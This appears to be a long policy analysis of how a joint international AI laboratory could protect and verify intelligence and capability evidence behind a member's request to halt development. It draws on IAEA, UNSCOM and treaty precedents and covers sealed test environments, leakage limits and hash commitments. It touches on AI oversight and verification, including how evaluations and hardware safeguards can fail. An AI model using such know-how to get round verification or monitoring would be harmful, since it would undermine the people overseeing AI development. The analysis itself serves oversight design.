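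This is a poor fit for a halt for two reasons. The agreement is between the agency and the state under inspection, so a third state that supplies intelligence is not a party to the promise. The exception for the 35-state board could also let a rival see the details. At a joint laboratory governed by nine founders, a board exception might reveal the evidence to every government the halting member wanted to keep it from.

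Intelligence services have a rule that suits the supplier much better. Under originator control, also called the third-party rule, a service that receives information may not pass it on without permission from the service that provided it. The ban can even apply to sharing with the bodies that oversee the receiving service. If the halting member gave the receiving office a file on these terms, the office would need that member's consent for each new reader.

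The office would be almost useless, though, if the halting member had complete control over who reads the file. That member could let its friends read it and refuse everyone else, or withdraw permission as soon as an expert asked an awkward question. A workable compromise might be for the halting member to agree to a fixed group of readers when it deposits the file. It could veto additions, but it couldn't remove a reader or take back a document until the members had decided on its request.

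### Sending everything to the United States and China

A detailed AI proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, does nearly the opposite. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, contains a draft treaty that would stop the development of AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. The treaty would not create a joint laboratory, but its institutions would need to handle similar evidence. The United States and China would initially make up its Executive Council. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, and one of its divisions, Information Consolidation, would receive reports from governments and whistleblowers.

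Article X tells this division to take precautions to protect state secrets, commercial secrets and other confidential information. MIRI's researchers add in their notes that the division's security must be good enough to convince intelligence services that sharing carries minimal risk to their methods. But a later paragraph of the article requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it "receives or generates", without filtering or withholding any of it.

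There are serious reasons for this rule. MIRI's researchers assume that the two governments will not trust each other and that each will insist on judging compliance from its own analysis. Independent checks by both could also catch something the technical body missed. If officials could choose what to pass on, each government might suspect them of telling the other more. Neither government is likely to give up such a valuable technology based on the claims of an office it cannot check.

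The rule could do serious harm to a state that shares secret evidence. If Japan intercepted messages about a hidden Chinese data centre and gave them to the technical body, the body would have to give them to China. It would also have to give China any American intelligence about China. A careful government would keep such evidence to itself, remove most of the details before sharing it, or tell only its allies. The technical body would then miss much of the intelligence that MIRI expects it to rely on.

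Whistleblowers would have a similar problem. The draft lets them report anonymously and allows their identities to be disclosed only when strictly necessary, but it doesn't settle whether this protection overrides the duty to pass everything on. An engineer who reported a secret project in China or the United States would need to know, because even an anonymous report may contain details that only a few colleagues knew.

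The rule is much easier to defend for information that the technical body collects itself, such as readings from monitoring equipment in data centres. No informant is at risk, and the state under inspection already knows what equipment is in the building. The draft could require unfiltered sharing of declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, and put intelligence from governments under a modified form of originator control. MIRI's researchers mention originator control as a possible model for protecting secrets when the technical body checks compliance with the ban on dangerous research. The two powers would probably resist the change, because the office could then hold evidence about either power that the power itself could not see.

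### The IAEA's stolen documents

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA sent its member states a confidential report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), after its board requested a full assessment of Iran's past nuclear work. According to a news agency account carried by NDTV, *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, the IAEA also said in the report that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed its highly confidential documents.

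Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, noted that the documents included questions that inspectors intended to ask on coming visits. Iran could have used these to prepare its answers or clean up a site before the inspectors arrived. The IAEA did not explain how Iran got the documents. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told reporters that the matter dated back a few years. Asked whether the papers were Iranian ones that Israel had seized and given to the agency, he said no, and added that the agency received documents from member states and made its own assessments. His answer leaves open whether Iran obtained intelligence that another government had supplied in confidence, which is what a halting member would most want to know.

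Iran replied within days in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran called the accusation slanderous, complained that the agency had presented no proof, and demanded a retraction. The IAEA had announced its conclusion but withheld the evidence, perhaps because the evidence would have shown how it detected the theft. An office that catches a member stealing a sealed file would face the same dilemma as the halting member over whether to disclose its evidence.

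Iran also accused the agency of leaking. *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, relayed a claim by an unnamed Iranian intelligence source that the IAEA had secretly passed Israel Iran's confidential letters and the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. According to Ynetnews' *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, one of the documents Iran published as support appears to be a plan for a university panel discussion with a former Israeli envoy to the agency. The Jerusalem Post described others as publicly available records of Grossi's visits. These documents do not establish that anyone at the IAEA gave Israel a secret.

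The dispute continued in November 2026, when the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation accused Grossi of passing information to the country's enemies, as Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reported. Nine days later, in Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry complained that the agency's reports repeatedly reached Western media before their official release. He has a point about the leaks, though not necessarily about who is behind them. Reuters had seen the confidential May 2025 report that accused Iran of taking confidential documents, but the report went to the member states, so many governments could have leaked it.

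A receiving office should expect to be accused of leaking even if it does nothing wrong, because a state implicated by the evidence gains by discrediting the office. Numbering the copies and logging every reader would help to trace a real leak, and would let an outside auditor check an allegation without publishing the file.

### Inspectors as cover for spies

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) failed in another way. The Security Council created it in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it borrowed staff, equipment and spy-plane flights from governments. As Iraq became better at hiding things, inspectors also began to intercept Iraqi communications, which they needed foreign agencies to decode.

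Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were spies. In early 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover without the commission's knowledge. UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites sent pictures to Baghdad by radio, and the American technicians who built the relay stations had hidden antennas in them to pick up Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM's inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and never returned. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors were United Nations employees instead of staff on loan from governments.

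The government that abused UNSCOM was one of its most generous helpers, and it gained access by doing work that UNSCOM needed. A joint laboratory would be vulnerable to the same abuse. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have a majority of the votes and would be an obvious supplier of security engineers and encrypted computers. Other members would have reason to suspect that those computers might also collect intelligence for the United States. The receiving office could reduce the danger by employing its own staff, having engineers from at least two rival members examine its equipment, and never letting one government maintain the system alone. It should also accept intelligence from members without supplying any in return, so that nobody can use it to trade intelligence.

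Members would still argue over whom the office hires. Iran's safeguards agreement lets it reject individual inspectors. In its 2025 note, Iran acknowledged withdrawing approval from some inspectors after three European states acted against it on the IAEA's board, and argued that nobody could expect it to trust inspectors from such states. A laboratory might let each member reject a few candidates when the standing group of readers is first chosen, but none after a halt request arrives. Otherwise an accused state could reject the most competent reader just when that reader was needed.

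### How secret is secret enough?

After the IAEA's loss and the misuse of UNSCOM, a cautious government might refuse to share any evidence. Carnegie and Carson's point that secrecy need not be perfect is a sound reply, but how much it helps depends on what the evidence contains and who might steal it.

Let *B* be the value of the halt to the halting member, *q* the increase in the chance of a halt if it shares the file, and *L* its loss if the file leaks. Sharing is worthwhile if the chance of a leak is below *qB/L*. Suppose, for illustration, that a leak would lose the member its source, that this loss is five times the value of the halt, and that sharing raises the chance of a halt by 50 percentage points. The member can then accept a leak risk of up to 10%. The risk might well be higher than that if every government receives the file, but a decent vault might keep it below 10%.

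A leak matters if it reaches someone who can use the information. If a file concerns a small state's hidden laboratory, a large power can read it without the small state learning anything. In the 2025 case, however, the IAEA concluded that the documents had reached the state under inspection. In a joint laboratory, the accused state might have employees in the building and accounts on the network, so the risk could be highest for the files whose leak would do the most damage. The vault should at least be on a separate network and have no readers from the accused state.

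The security a vault needs also depends on how long the evidence must stay secret. The weak points of a power grid need protection until engineers have repaired them, which might take months. A vault that would probably fail within ten years could be adequate for that, but less so for the name of an informant.

Hazardous technical detail is the hardest case. A leak would mostly hurt people outside the halting member's government, so the laboratory's rules should set the acceptable risk of a leak. If a method would let any competent team build a far more dangerous model, even a 1% chance of a leak may be too high, and it may be best if the office never holds a copy.

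Alternatively, the file could stay in a secure room in the halting member's country, much as the OPCW leaves sensitive plans locked up at the plant, and the cleared readers could travel to it. The receiving office would keep a list of the contents, a log of visits and a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file after the member registered it. The fingerprint could not show whether the member had put everything relevant in the file. The halting member would control the room and could make visits difficult, so the rules should suspend its request if it turns an approved reader away.

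## Handing over intelligence and having it checked

A secure receiving office only keeps evidence safe, so a review panel of cleared experts checks whether the evidence is true. The panel examines the sealed file and reports a conclusion to the members. How much it can find out depends on what the halting member lets it see, and intelligence services usually prefer to show as little as possible.

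### Telling, showing and depositing

A state can describe its intelligence in an oral briefing, let officials look at the material without keeping copies, or hand over a file. In an annex on Iran's suspected weapons research, the IAEA (2011) took some care to distinguish what governments had told it, what they had shown it and what it had been able to examine for itself.

A briefing protects the source best. The briefer can leave out how the state got the information and leaves no paper to steal. The listeners can ask questions, but they can test the answers only against what they already know. In the annex, for example, the IAEA wrote that a member state had "advised" it that Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist said to lead the weapons work, had moved his office in February 2011. The IAEA named the new site but mentioned no document.

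Experts who view the material without keeping a copy can judge whether the technical content makes sense and fits what they have seen elsewhere. But the supplier stays in control of the material, so the experts can't send a page to a forensic laboratory or reread it six months later when a new fact makes one paragraph important.

Longer access allows better tests. One government let IAEA experts examine electronic files from computers seized from a nuclear smuggling network. The experts had already reviewed weapon design papers that the network sold to Libya, so they could compare the two sets. The computers held some of the same documents, along with newer versions.

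A deposited file gives the recipient the most to examine, but it also harms the supplier the most if it leaks. Even then, the recipient may not have the original. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, notes that a government may degrade photographs before giving them to the IAEA, which protects the camera's secrets but makes the pictures harder to authenticate. Similarly, the original recording of an intercepted message, with its timing and routing data, is much harder to fake than a translated transcript, which anybody could have typed, but it reveals much more about how the interception worked.

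A joint laboratory could accept briefings as tips that start an inquiry, but not as the sole basis for a conclusion. Before reaching a conclusion, the panel should at least have seen the underlying material and been free to look at it again.

### North Korea, 1992–1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992, and in May the country declared its nuclear material. This included some plutonium, which can be used in nuclear weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and operators separate it chemically in a process called reprocessing, which leaves radioactive waste. North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990.

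IAEA inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. By July, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the results had begun to contradict North Korea's declaration. The plutonium matched neither the waste nor the declared history of the fuel. The agency could not rule out that North Korea had more plutonium than it admitted, whether grams or kilograms.

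The inspectors had also wiped surfaces in the plant to collect traces of material. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American government laboratory PNNL, an IAEA official recalled that the North Koreans let them do so without realising how much the wipes could reveal. The agency had only just gained access to the technique, after failing to spot Iraq's weapons programme. Hans Blix, the agency's director, said of the results that "there are two gloves and they don't fit".

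If North Korea had reprocessed more fuel, there should have been more waste somewhere. In September inspectors briefly visited two sites that the agency suspected were linked to nuclear waste. One had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other looked like a one-storey building under military control, and the inspectors saw only the visible part. Later information indicated that it had another level below ground.

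The agency asked to return to take samples under the floor, and to visit one more site nearby. North Korea refused in January 1993, saying the sites were military and objecting to the agency's use of information from a third party. The agency's team replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites. Arms control agreements generally permit this use of intelligence, as Acton points out, though states still argue about it.

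On 9 February Blix requested a special inspection, which goes beyond the places an agency normally visits. The standard agreements already allowed such inspections, but states had been reluctant to use a procedure that implied suspicion. When the Board of Governors met later that month, the agency presented its findings and then satellite images from intelligence services. According to the official in the PNNL history, the images showed a waste area that somebody had later covered with earth and planted with grass and trees. Analysts could recognise it partly because it resembled a waste facility in Iraq. Blix's published report does not mention the images, so these details depend on one participant's memory.

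On 25 February the board called access to the sites "essential and urgent". North Korea refused again, and on 12 March the country announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. That September, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993), North Korean officials were still demanding an apology for an inspection request based on "false information from the third country".

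The samples made the pictures much more persuasive. IAEA inspectors had collected them from North Korea's own plant, so a board member who distrusted American intelligence could still believe that something was wrong with the declaration. Before the board saw any pictures, the samples had already raised the question of where the missing waste was. Without them, the board would have seen only a military building and some landscaping, which are easy to explain innocently. Faulty records might have explained the samples, but it was much harder to explain why a country with faulty records had also buried what looked like a waste site.

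In its final decision, the board found that North Korea had refused access it considered essential, and that the agency therefore could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. This finding did not depend on the pictures, and the board never found that North Korea had made extra plutonium. Any government could confirm the refusal without seeing secret evidence. A joint laboratory could do the same by letting the review panel request a specific, limited visit and report the answer to every member. A refusal would not prove the accusation, since states have other reasons to keep foreigners out of military buildings, but it would give the members grounds to act that nobody had to keep secret.

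### Iran and the "alleged studies"

In the Iranian case, the IAEA received intelligence before it had any comparable physical evidence, and it spent ten years trying to find some. In 2005 a member state told the agency about a collection of documents, which the agency came to call the "alleged studies". They described work on a uranium compound known as green salt, tests of high explosives, and a redesign of the nose of Iran's Shahab-3 missile to carry a new payload. The collection ran to more than a thousand pages and included letters, reports, videos and engineering drawings.

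The agency put the allegations to Iran between February and May 2008. Iran's reply, which included a 117-page presentation, confirmed some of the names, places and organisations in the documents but called the documents forged and the data fabricated. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) records Iran's complaint that it had seen only electronic versions and could not prove a forgery without copies. In *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, a statement on the site Iran Watch, Iran said it had been told that the United States would not let the agency hand over copies.

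The agency's director largely agreed that this was a problem. In June, ElBaradei (2008) said in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* that the agency itself had received much of the material only in electronic form and had no authority to give Iran copies. He suggested releasing the documents that would not help anyone build a weapon, including those that appeared to connect the three kinds of work. In September he publicly called on the governments that supplied the documents to let the agency share them with Iran.

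The missing connection mattered a great deal because a missile redesign is much more suspicious if it belongs to the same programme as a secret uranium project. In May 2008 the agency could not show Iran that the two were linked. Somebody later showed the agency documents that established the link. An important step in the argument therefore depended on documents about which the agency said only that it had been shown them.

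Iran's complaint about not receiving copies was reasonable for forensic tests, which can't be done on ink or a seal shown on a screen. It was a weaker excuse for not discussing the contents. The agency asked Iran to say which parts of the documents were correct and which were invented, and to provide originals of letters that Iran acknowledged existed. It also asked to meet people named in the documents and to visit three workshops where Iranians had supposedly made missile parts. Iran could have done most of this without copies, although it also said that answering would expose secrets about its ordinary missiles. An accused member's right to see evidence is a separate question from whether the evidence is true, but withholding it also makes it harder for the panel to test, because the accused member is the best-informed critic.

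### Were the documents genuine?

The journalist and historian Porter (2009) made the most detailed public case against the documents in *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged*. Iran's ambassador told him that the supposedly top secret papers had no security markings and that letters from defence officials lacked government seals. An unnamed senior IAEA official confirmed that the markings were missing but said this was "not a killer argument", because the supplying governments might have removed them. According to Porter, the official indicated that the agency had not asked whether they had. This was a serious omission, since the agency could easily have done so.

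Another dispute was about a letter from an engineering firm to a company called Kimia Maadan. The letter's text was innocuous, but the copy supplied to the IAEA had handwritten notes linking it to people in the alleged weapons project. Iran produced an original with no notes. The agency argued that this original showed a direct link between the documents and Iran. The senior official suggested that Iran might have erased the notes, or that there were two originals. The original does show that whoever assembled the collection had access to at least one real Iranian paper, but a forger who added the notes to a real letter would have had the same access.

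A draft IAEA assessment treated the documents as credible partly because they named real people and institutions. A senior official quoted by Common Dreams (2009) objected that such names were easy to find and that it was "not difficult to cook up such a document". Porter also contrasted the agency's patience in the Iranian case with its work in 2003, when it exposed papers about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger as forgeries by comparing their form, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence. The agency criticised Iran for concentrating on the documents' form.

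ElBaradei never settled whether the information was authentic. In an *Introductory Statement* to the board, he listed authenticity among the most difficult and important remaining questions. Under his successor, Yukiya Amano, the IAEA called the information "overall, credible" in its 2011 annex.

By then, Amano's staff had met the supplying state several times and questioned it about its forensic tests and underlying sources. More than ten member states had provided other material, such as travel and financial records. The agency had also gathered its own evidence from satellite images, published research and interviews, including one with a leading figure in the smuggling network. It judged that all this information was consistent on the technical content, the people and organisations involved, and the dates.

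This is a reasonable answer to the charge that nobody checked, but it doesn't fully answer the charge of forgery. The agency did not say what the supplier had told it about the missing markings. Outsiders also could not tell how many of the ten states had their own sources and how many had passed on information from an ally. Agreement between the documents is also weaker evidence that they are genuine if one person could have written them all.

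The agency got better tests in 2015, when Iran agreed to a timetable for resolving the remaining questions as part of wider nuclear negotiations. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) went through twelve areas separately. These are some of the results:

| Allegation | How the agency checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops made parts for the redesigned missile | Visited two and watched videos of all three | The workshops matched the documents' descriptions |
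| Iran installed a large cylinder for explosive tests at the Parchin military site | Visited, took samples and obtained new satellite images | The cylinder was gone, but images supported its presence in 2000 |
| Iran developed fast detonators suited to a bomb | Examined Iran's explanations and test results | Relevant to a bomb, but with growing civilian and military uses |
| The programme had kilograms of uranium metal | Re-examined the accounts of a known stock | Any such amount was within measurement uncertainty |
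| Iran worked on a neutron source to start the explosion | Reassessed the indicators | One indicator was weaker than the agency had thought |

Parchin shows that physical evidence is valuable and that an accused state can easily spoil it. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The agency's samples contained no trace of the chemicals that long-term storage should have left, so they counted against Iran's account. But the agency had first asked to visit in February 2012 and did not get in until September 2015. In between, satellite images showed Iran covering the building, replacing walls and part of the roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground. The agency concluded that these changes had seriously undermined its ability to verify anything.

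The IAEA's overall finding was more limited than its stated suspicion in 2011 that some weapons work might still be going on. It now concluded that Iran had coordinated such work before the end of 2003 and done some afterwards. According to the text in USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some skills. The IAEA had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

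The workshops are probably the best single piece of evidence that the documents were at least partly genuine, because the details of a workshop are harder to look up than a general's name. This evidence doesn't show what the workshops had made. In 2018 Israel took half a ton of files from an Iranian archive. The FDD (2019), an American institute that favours a hard line on Iran, argued that the files revealed sites unknown to the IAEA and work that continued after 2003. The files supported much of the earlier picture, but they too came from a government with a strong interest in the result.

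### Who has intelligence to share

Both cases depended on a few governments choosing to help. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested whether better protection of intelligence makes such help more likely, using new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency improved its protections, there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities, as well as the increase in sharing already mentioned.

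The theory predicts the increase in sharing, which is encouraging for anyone designing a receiving office, but it is hard to be sure that better protection caused it. The IAEA changed many of its practices after discovering Iraq's hidden programme in 1991. Governments were also more worried about proliferation by then, and might have shared more even if the agency had not improved how it protected their intelligence. The number of suspected facilities may have fallen because states built fewer of them or hid them better.

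A record of secret sharing will also inevitably have gaps. Carnegie and Carson's replication data include documents from the CIA's public reading room, the IAEA and several historical archives. Disclosures that remain classified are probably missing, and they may be the ones that needed the most protection. The study therefore supports the claim that secure storage encourages sharing better than it predicts how much intelligence a new AI laboratory would receive.

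Carnegie and Carson also warn that the arrangement gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence. In their draft book chapter, they describe the United States as the leader in collecting intelligence and list Russia, China, India, Pakistan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Israel as other strong collectors. Only three of the nine founders in Forethought's plan are among these countries. The other six could seldom use their own intelligence to bring a case or contradict one. Even if every state shared its intelligence honestly, the laboratory would mostly investigate the concerns of the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

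Some states subject to IAEA inspections have objected to the agency's use of intelligence. Hibbs reports that Russian diplomats changed the agency's phrase "information-driven safeguards" to "intelligence-driven", and Iran adopted the complaint. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, estimated that perhaps a dozen states were unwilling to endorse the agency's plans for further changes. Some of them had things to hide or friends to protect, but they were also reasonably worried about who chooses the targets.

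### How a review panel could check a file

Suppose the halting member deposits the two engineers' intercepted messages about a hidden data centre. The panel would start by examining where the messages came from and what has happened to them since. It should ask who intercepted them, how many organisations handled them, who translated them and what anyone removed. If the supplier has run forensic tests, the panel needs the results, including any that raised doubts. It should also ask for the least processed version it can get, even if it has to view it in the supplier's building.

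If the supplier refuses to say how it obtained the messages, the panel can still ask whether the same source has been right before, whether the source had direct access to the facts, and whether the supplier would have acted on the messages alone. An intelligence officer can usually answer these questions without naming anyone. If the supplier answers none of them, the panel should treat the messages as a tip.

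The next task is to find other sources and establish whether they are independent, which can change the panel's estimate considerably. Suppose the panel initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden training run, or odds of 1 to 9. It judges the messages five times as likely to exist if the run is real as if it is not, which raises the odds to 5 to 9, or about 36%. Satellite images then show a building with far more cooling equipment than its declared use requires, which the panel considers ten times as likely if the run is real. The odds become 50 to 9, or about 85%.

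If the second item is instead an ally's report based on the same messages, it adds almost nothing, and the panel should stay near 36%. Each supplier should therefore have to say whether its information ultimately came from another member. The panel should also check where press reports got their information. In 2012 the Associated Press published a graph, said to come from Iranian weapons research, that officials of a country critical of Iran had given it. Hibbs thought the IAEA had probably seen it already. If so, a panel that counted the article as new support would have counted the same graph twice.

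The possibility of forgery limits how confident documents alone can make the panel. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that somebody would produce a convincing set of messages even if no hidden run existed. The messages are then at most 20 times as likely if the run is real as if it is not, so they can raise a 10% starting probability to no more than about 69%. A thousand more pages from the same supplier would not raise that limit unless they made forgery less plausible.

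This is why the panel needs a test it can run itself. It could check the joint laboratory's records to see whether the two engineers had worked there and what they downloaded before leaving. It could buy commercial satellite images, ask chip suppliers about deliveries, or request a visit. If the evidence is a finding about a model's capabilities, the panel could repeat the test on the laboratory's own copy of the model. Before looking, the panel should write down what it expects to find if the accusation is true and if it is false, so that it is less likely to mistake an ordinary large building for a data centre.

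After Parchin, the panel should save satellite images and copy the laboratory's own logs before it requests a visit, because the accused member will learn from the request where to clean up. The panel should also do the quick checks first. About seven months passed between the first mismatch in North Korea's samples and the request for a special inspection, and a training run might finish in that time. The panel could get a first answer from the laboratory's records within days.

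The procedure should include a separate search for innocent explanations, preferably with one panel member responsible for making the best case for the accused. The building might belong to a bank or an ordinary cloud company. If that possibility means the cooling equipment is only twice as likely when the accusation is true as when it is false, the combined odds would be 10 to 9, a probability of about 53% instead of 85%.

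The panel also has to test innocent explanations. When Iran said it had developed its detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, it gave the IAEA a list of five such accidents. The agency found that these did not fit the dates and were unrelated to the detonator programme. Iran later supplied six more that did fit the dates, although at least one did not seem to involve a detonator. The agency also acknowledged that the detonators had real civilian uses, so it did not assume from Iran's poor explanation that they were for weapons.

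Finally, the panel should give a separate conclusion on each important claim. It might be confident that the building is a data centre, fairly confident that the two engineers work there, and unable to say what they are training. Members deciding on a halt need to know that the claim about training is the weak one, and a single verdict such as "credible" would hide that.

### Planted or selectively chosen evidence

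Crude forgeries, such as the Niger documents, contain mistakes like impossible dates, wrong titles, or a format that differs from genuine papers of the same period. A panel examining planted messages could compare their style with the engineers' earlier messages on the joint laboratory's network, and check whether the software they mention existed at the time.

A skilled forger would have done the same checks, so the panel learns more by looking for facts in the file that were hard to know and later proved correct. It should be suspicious if every accurate detail was already public or known to the supplier, and every detail that only an insider could know is impossible to check. The panel can also ask the supplier for material a forger would not have prepared, such as the engineers' routine messages from the week before. A real interception will often have captured some of these. A forger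 can invent them too, but each addition is another chance to make a mistake.

A document that fails a prediction may still be genuine. According to newspaper reporting that Porter cites, simulations by American government scientists suggested that the missile designs in the Iranian documents were meant for a nuclear weapon but would not have worked. Either a forger or real engineers might have made the mistakes. Such flaws help the panel detect a forgery only if it can say which kind of mistake a genuine author would not have made.

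Selective evidence is harder to detect because every item in the file may be real. The supplier might have intercepted four hundred messages and deposited the three that sound alarming. The signs would be missing replies, jumps in dates or numbering, and quotations that begin in the middle of an exchange. The panel should ask for all messages between the two engineers over a fixed period it chooses, and for a signed statement that the supplier knows of no evidence against its claim. It could also invite every other member to send contrary intelligence in confidence. If a later leak or a rival's file shows that the statement was false, the panel has good reason to discount that member's next request.

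A supplier can choose not to bring some cases, such as those against an ally, even if every file it hands over is complete and truthful. To detect this bias, the receiving office should keep a confidential tally of who supplied intelligence, whom it concerned and whether the panel confirmed it. With only nine members and perhaps a handful of requests, however, a pattern would take years to emerge. A quicker remedy is to let the panel look for the same signs in every member's territory whenever it investigates one of them. If it buys satellite images to look for unexplained cooling equipment in the accused country, it can buy them for the halting member's country too.

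## Demonstrating a danger without revealing how it arises

A capability finding is easier to check than an intelligence report, because a neutral party can run the test again. If a half-trained model broke into power-station equipment in 14 of 20 trials last week, the same saved version should do about as well this week. Members who oppose the halt then don't have to trust the member calling for it, as long as they trust whoever repeats the test.

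Repeating a demonstration of the danger normally requires the prompts and tools that the member calling for the halt wants to hide. Several methods limit who sees them, but the more a method hides, the more the other members have to rely on a test they cannot examine.

### Running the test again in private

The review panel could run the test itself. The receiving office would first save a copy of the model and record its digital fingerprint. Training keeps changing the model, so without this record an opposing member could later say the panel had tested the wrong version. The halting member would hand over its prompts, tools and copies of the equipment. The panel would then repeat the test on laboratory computers with no network connection, and run it on the previous model to see whether that model also passed.

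A model's answers vary from run to run, so the panel should compare success rates and not expect identical transcripts. A result of 11 out of 20 would fit the original 14 reasonably well, but 2 out of 20 would not. A low score could also mean the panel used the tools badly, so one of the original testers should be available to answer questions, and the panel should try again before it rejects the finding.

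The panel learns everything, technicians who maintain the computers may see some of it in the logs, and the other members learn only the conclusion. Because the panel can read the prompts, it can notice, for example, that the testers had given the model the password. This method checks the finding better than the others do, and it needs no new technology. The UK AI Security Institute already tests companies' unreleased models by agreement. This should be easier at a joint laboratory, because the members own the model.

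### Reporting the score and withholding the tasks

The halting member may not want even the panel to read every task. In that case, the halting member's own testers could run the tasks while a panel member confirms which model they are using, counts the trials and records the results. The laboratory would then receive a general description of the tasks, along with the scores of the tested model and the previous one.

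Another reason organisations that write AI benchmarks often withhold questions is that a model trained on them can score well without having the ability being tested. The questions are not always kept from the model's developer. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI, which had paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, had access to most of the problems, but not to a held-back set. A report to the members should therefore list everyone who has seen the tasks, including the people training the model.

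The score reveals the subject of the test and roughly how good the model is at it. It proves that the model can do these tasks, but a reader cannot tell whether "take control of a substation" was difficult or almost trivial. The panel could partly fix this by reading 3 of the 20 tasks in full, chosen at random. If the halting member had made ten of the tasks far too easy, the panel would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one. With four such tasks, the chance would fall to about 51%. A laboratory could use this method today, although it reveals three of the tasks to the panel.

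### A sealed computer that answers yes or no

A computer could also run the test without anyone seeing the prompts or the transcript. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that countries wanting to evaluate each other's models could use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. The environment would run only code that both sides had approved.

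In a joint laboratory, the members would first read and approve the testing program. The processor would produce a signed statement identifying the program it had loaded. The member seeking the halt would check this statement and only then send the key that decrypts its prompts. The program would run the trials, compare the number of successes with an agreed threshold, output "yes" or "no", and erase everything else.

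If the hardware works as intended, a "yes" proves that the approved program got that result from that model. Scher and Thiergart warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Their warning looks justified, because in October 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from the protected parts of recent Intel and AMD processors, using physical access to the machines and less than $1,000 of equipment. A state that hosts one of the laboratory's data centres would have that access. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also found severe security problems with relying on features built into chips, and noted that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies the paper discussed.

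Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for advanced technology. The laboratory could put ordinary computers in a locked room, have engineers from rival members inspect them, post guards from both sides, and destroy the storage drives after the test. This is feasible in 2026, but the members would have to prepare the room before a dispute starts, because after that they would probably argue for weeks about the equipment.

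### How much an answer gives away

One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. An output with *m* possible values reveals at most log₂ *m* bits on average.

| What the members receive | Possible results | Maximum average leak |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Yes, no or "the test did not finish" | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Number of successes in 20 trials | 21 | 4.4 bits |
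| Success rate to a tenth of a percentage point | 1,001 | 10 bits |

The answers to *k* yes-or-no questions can distinguish between 2ᵏ possibilities. A rival that knows the finding concerns one of 256 abilities could identify it with eight questions, each eliminating half the remaining abilities. If nine members each asked three questions and pooled the answers, their 27 answers could distinguish between about 134 million possibilities. The laboratory should therefore limit the total number of questions about each finding, not the number per member, and let the panel write the questions.

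The timing of the answer can also leak information. If the sealed computer stops as soon as the model succeeds, outsiders who can see which minute of the hour it stopped could learn almost six more bits. The office can prevent this by releasing every answer at a time fixed in advance.

These limits protect long secrets well, but they protect ideas much less. English text contains roughly one bit of information per letter, so a 500-letter prompt contains about 500 bits, and nobody could reconstruct it from eight answers. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit on average, but a surprising answer can reveal more. If other laboratories thought there was a 1% chance that the model had some ability, a "yes" would give them log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The findings that members most need to hear about are often surprising, so the panel leaks the most when it confirms them.

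### Committing to a file in advance

The halting member may want to show that it already has the evidence before it lets anyone read it. It can do this with a cryptographic commitment, by publishing a code calculated from the file with a public procedure called a hash function. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character code. When the member later shows the file to the panel, the panel repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match. There is no known practical way to make a different file with the same code.

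The code reveals almost nothing about a long, unpredictable file. But if the file contained only the number of successes in 20 trials, a rival could hash all 21 possible numbers and see which hash matched the code. The halting member can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

A commitment proves that the file existed when the member published its hash and that nobody has changed it since. The contents could still be false. A forged transcript can be hashed like any other file, so the panel would still have to authenticate the contents. A member could also commit to ten contradictory reports and later open only the one that turned out to be right. To stop this, the receiving office could number every commitment and require the member to open all of them to the panel.

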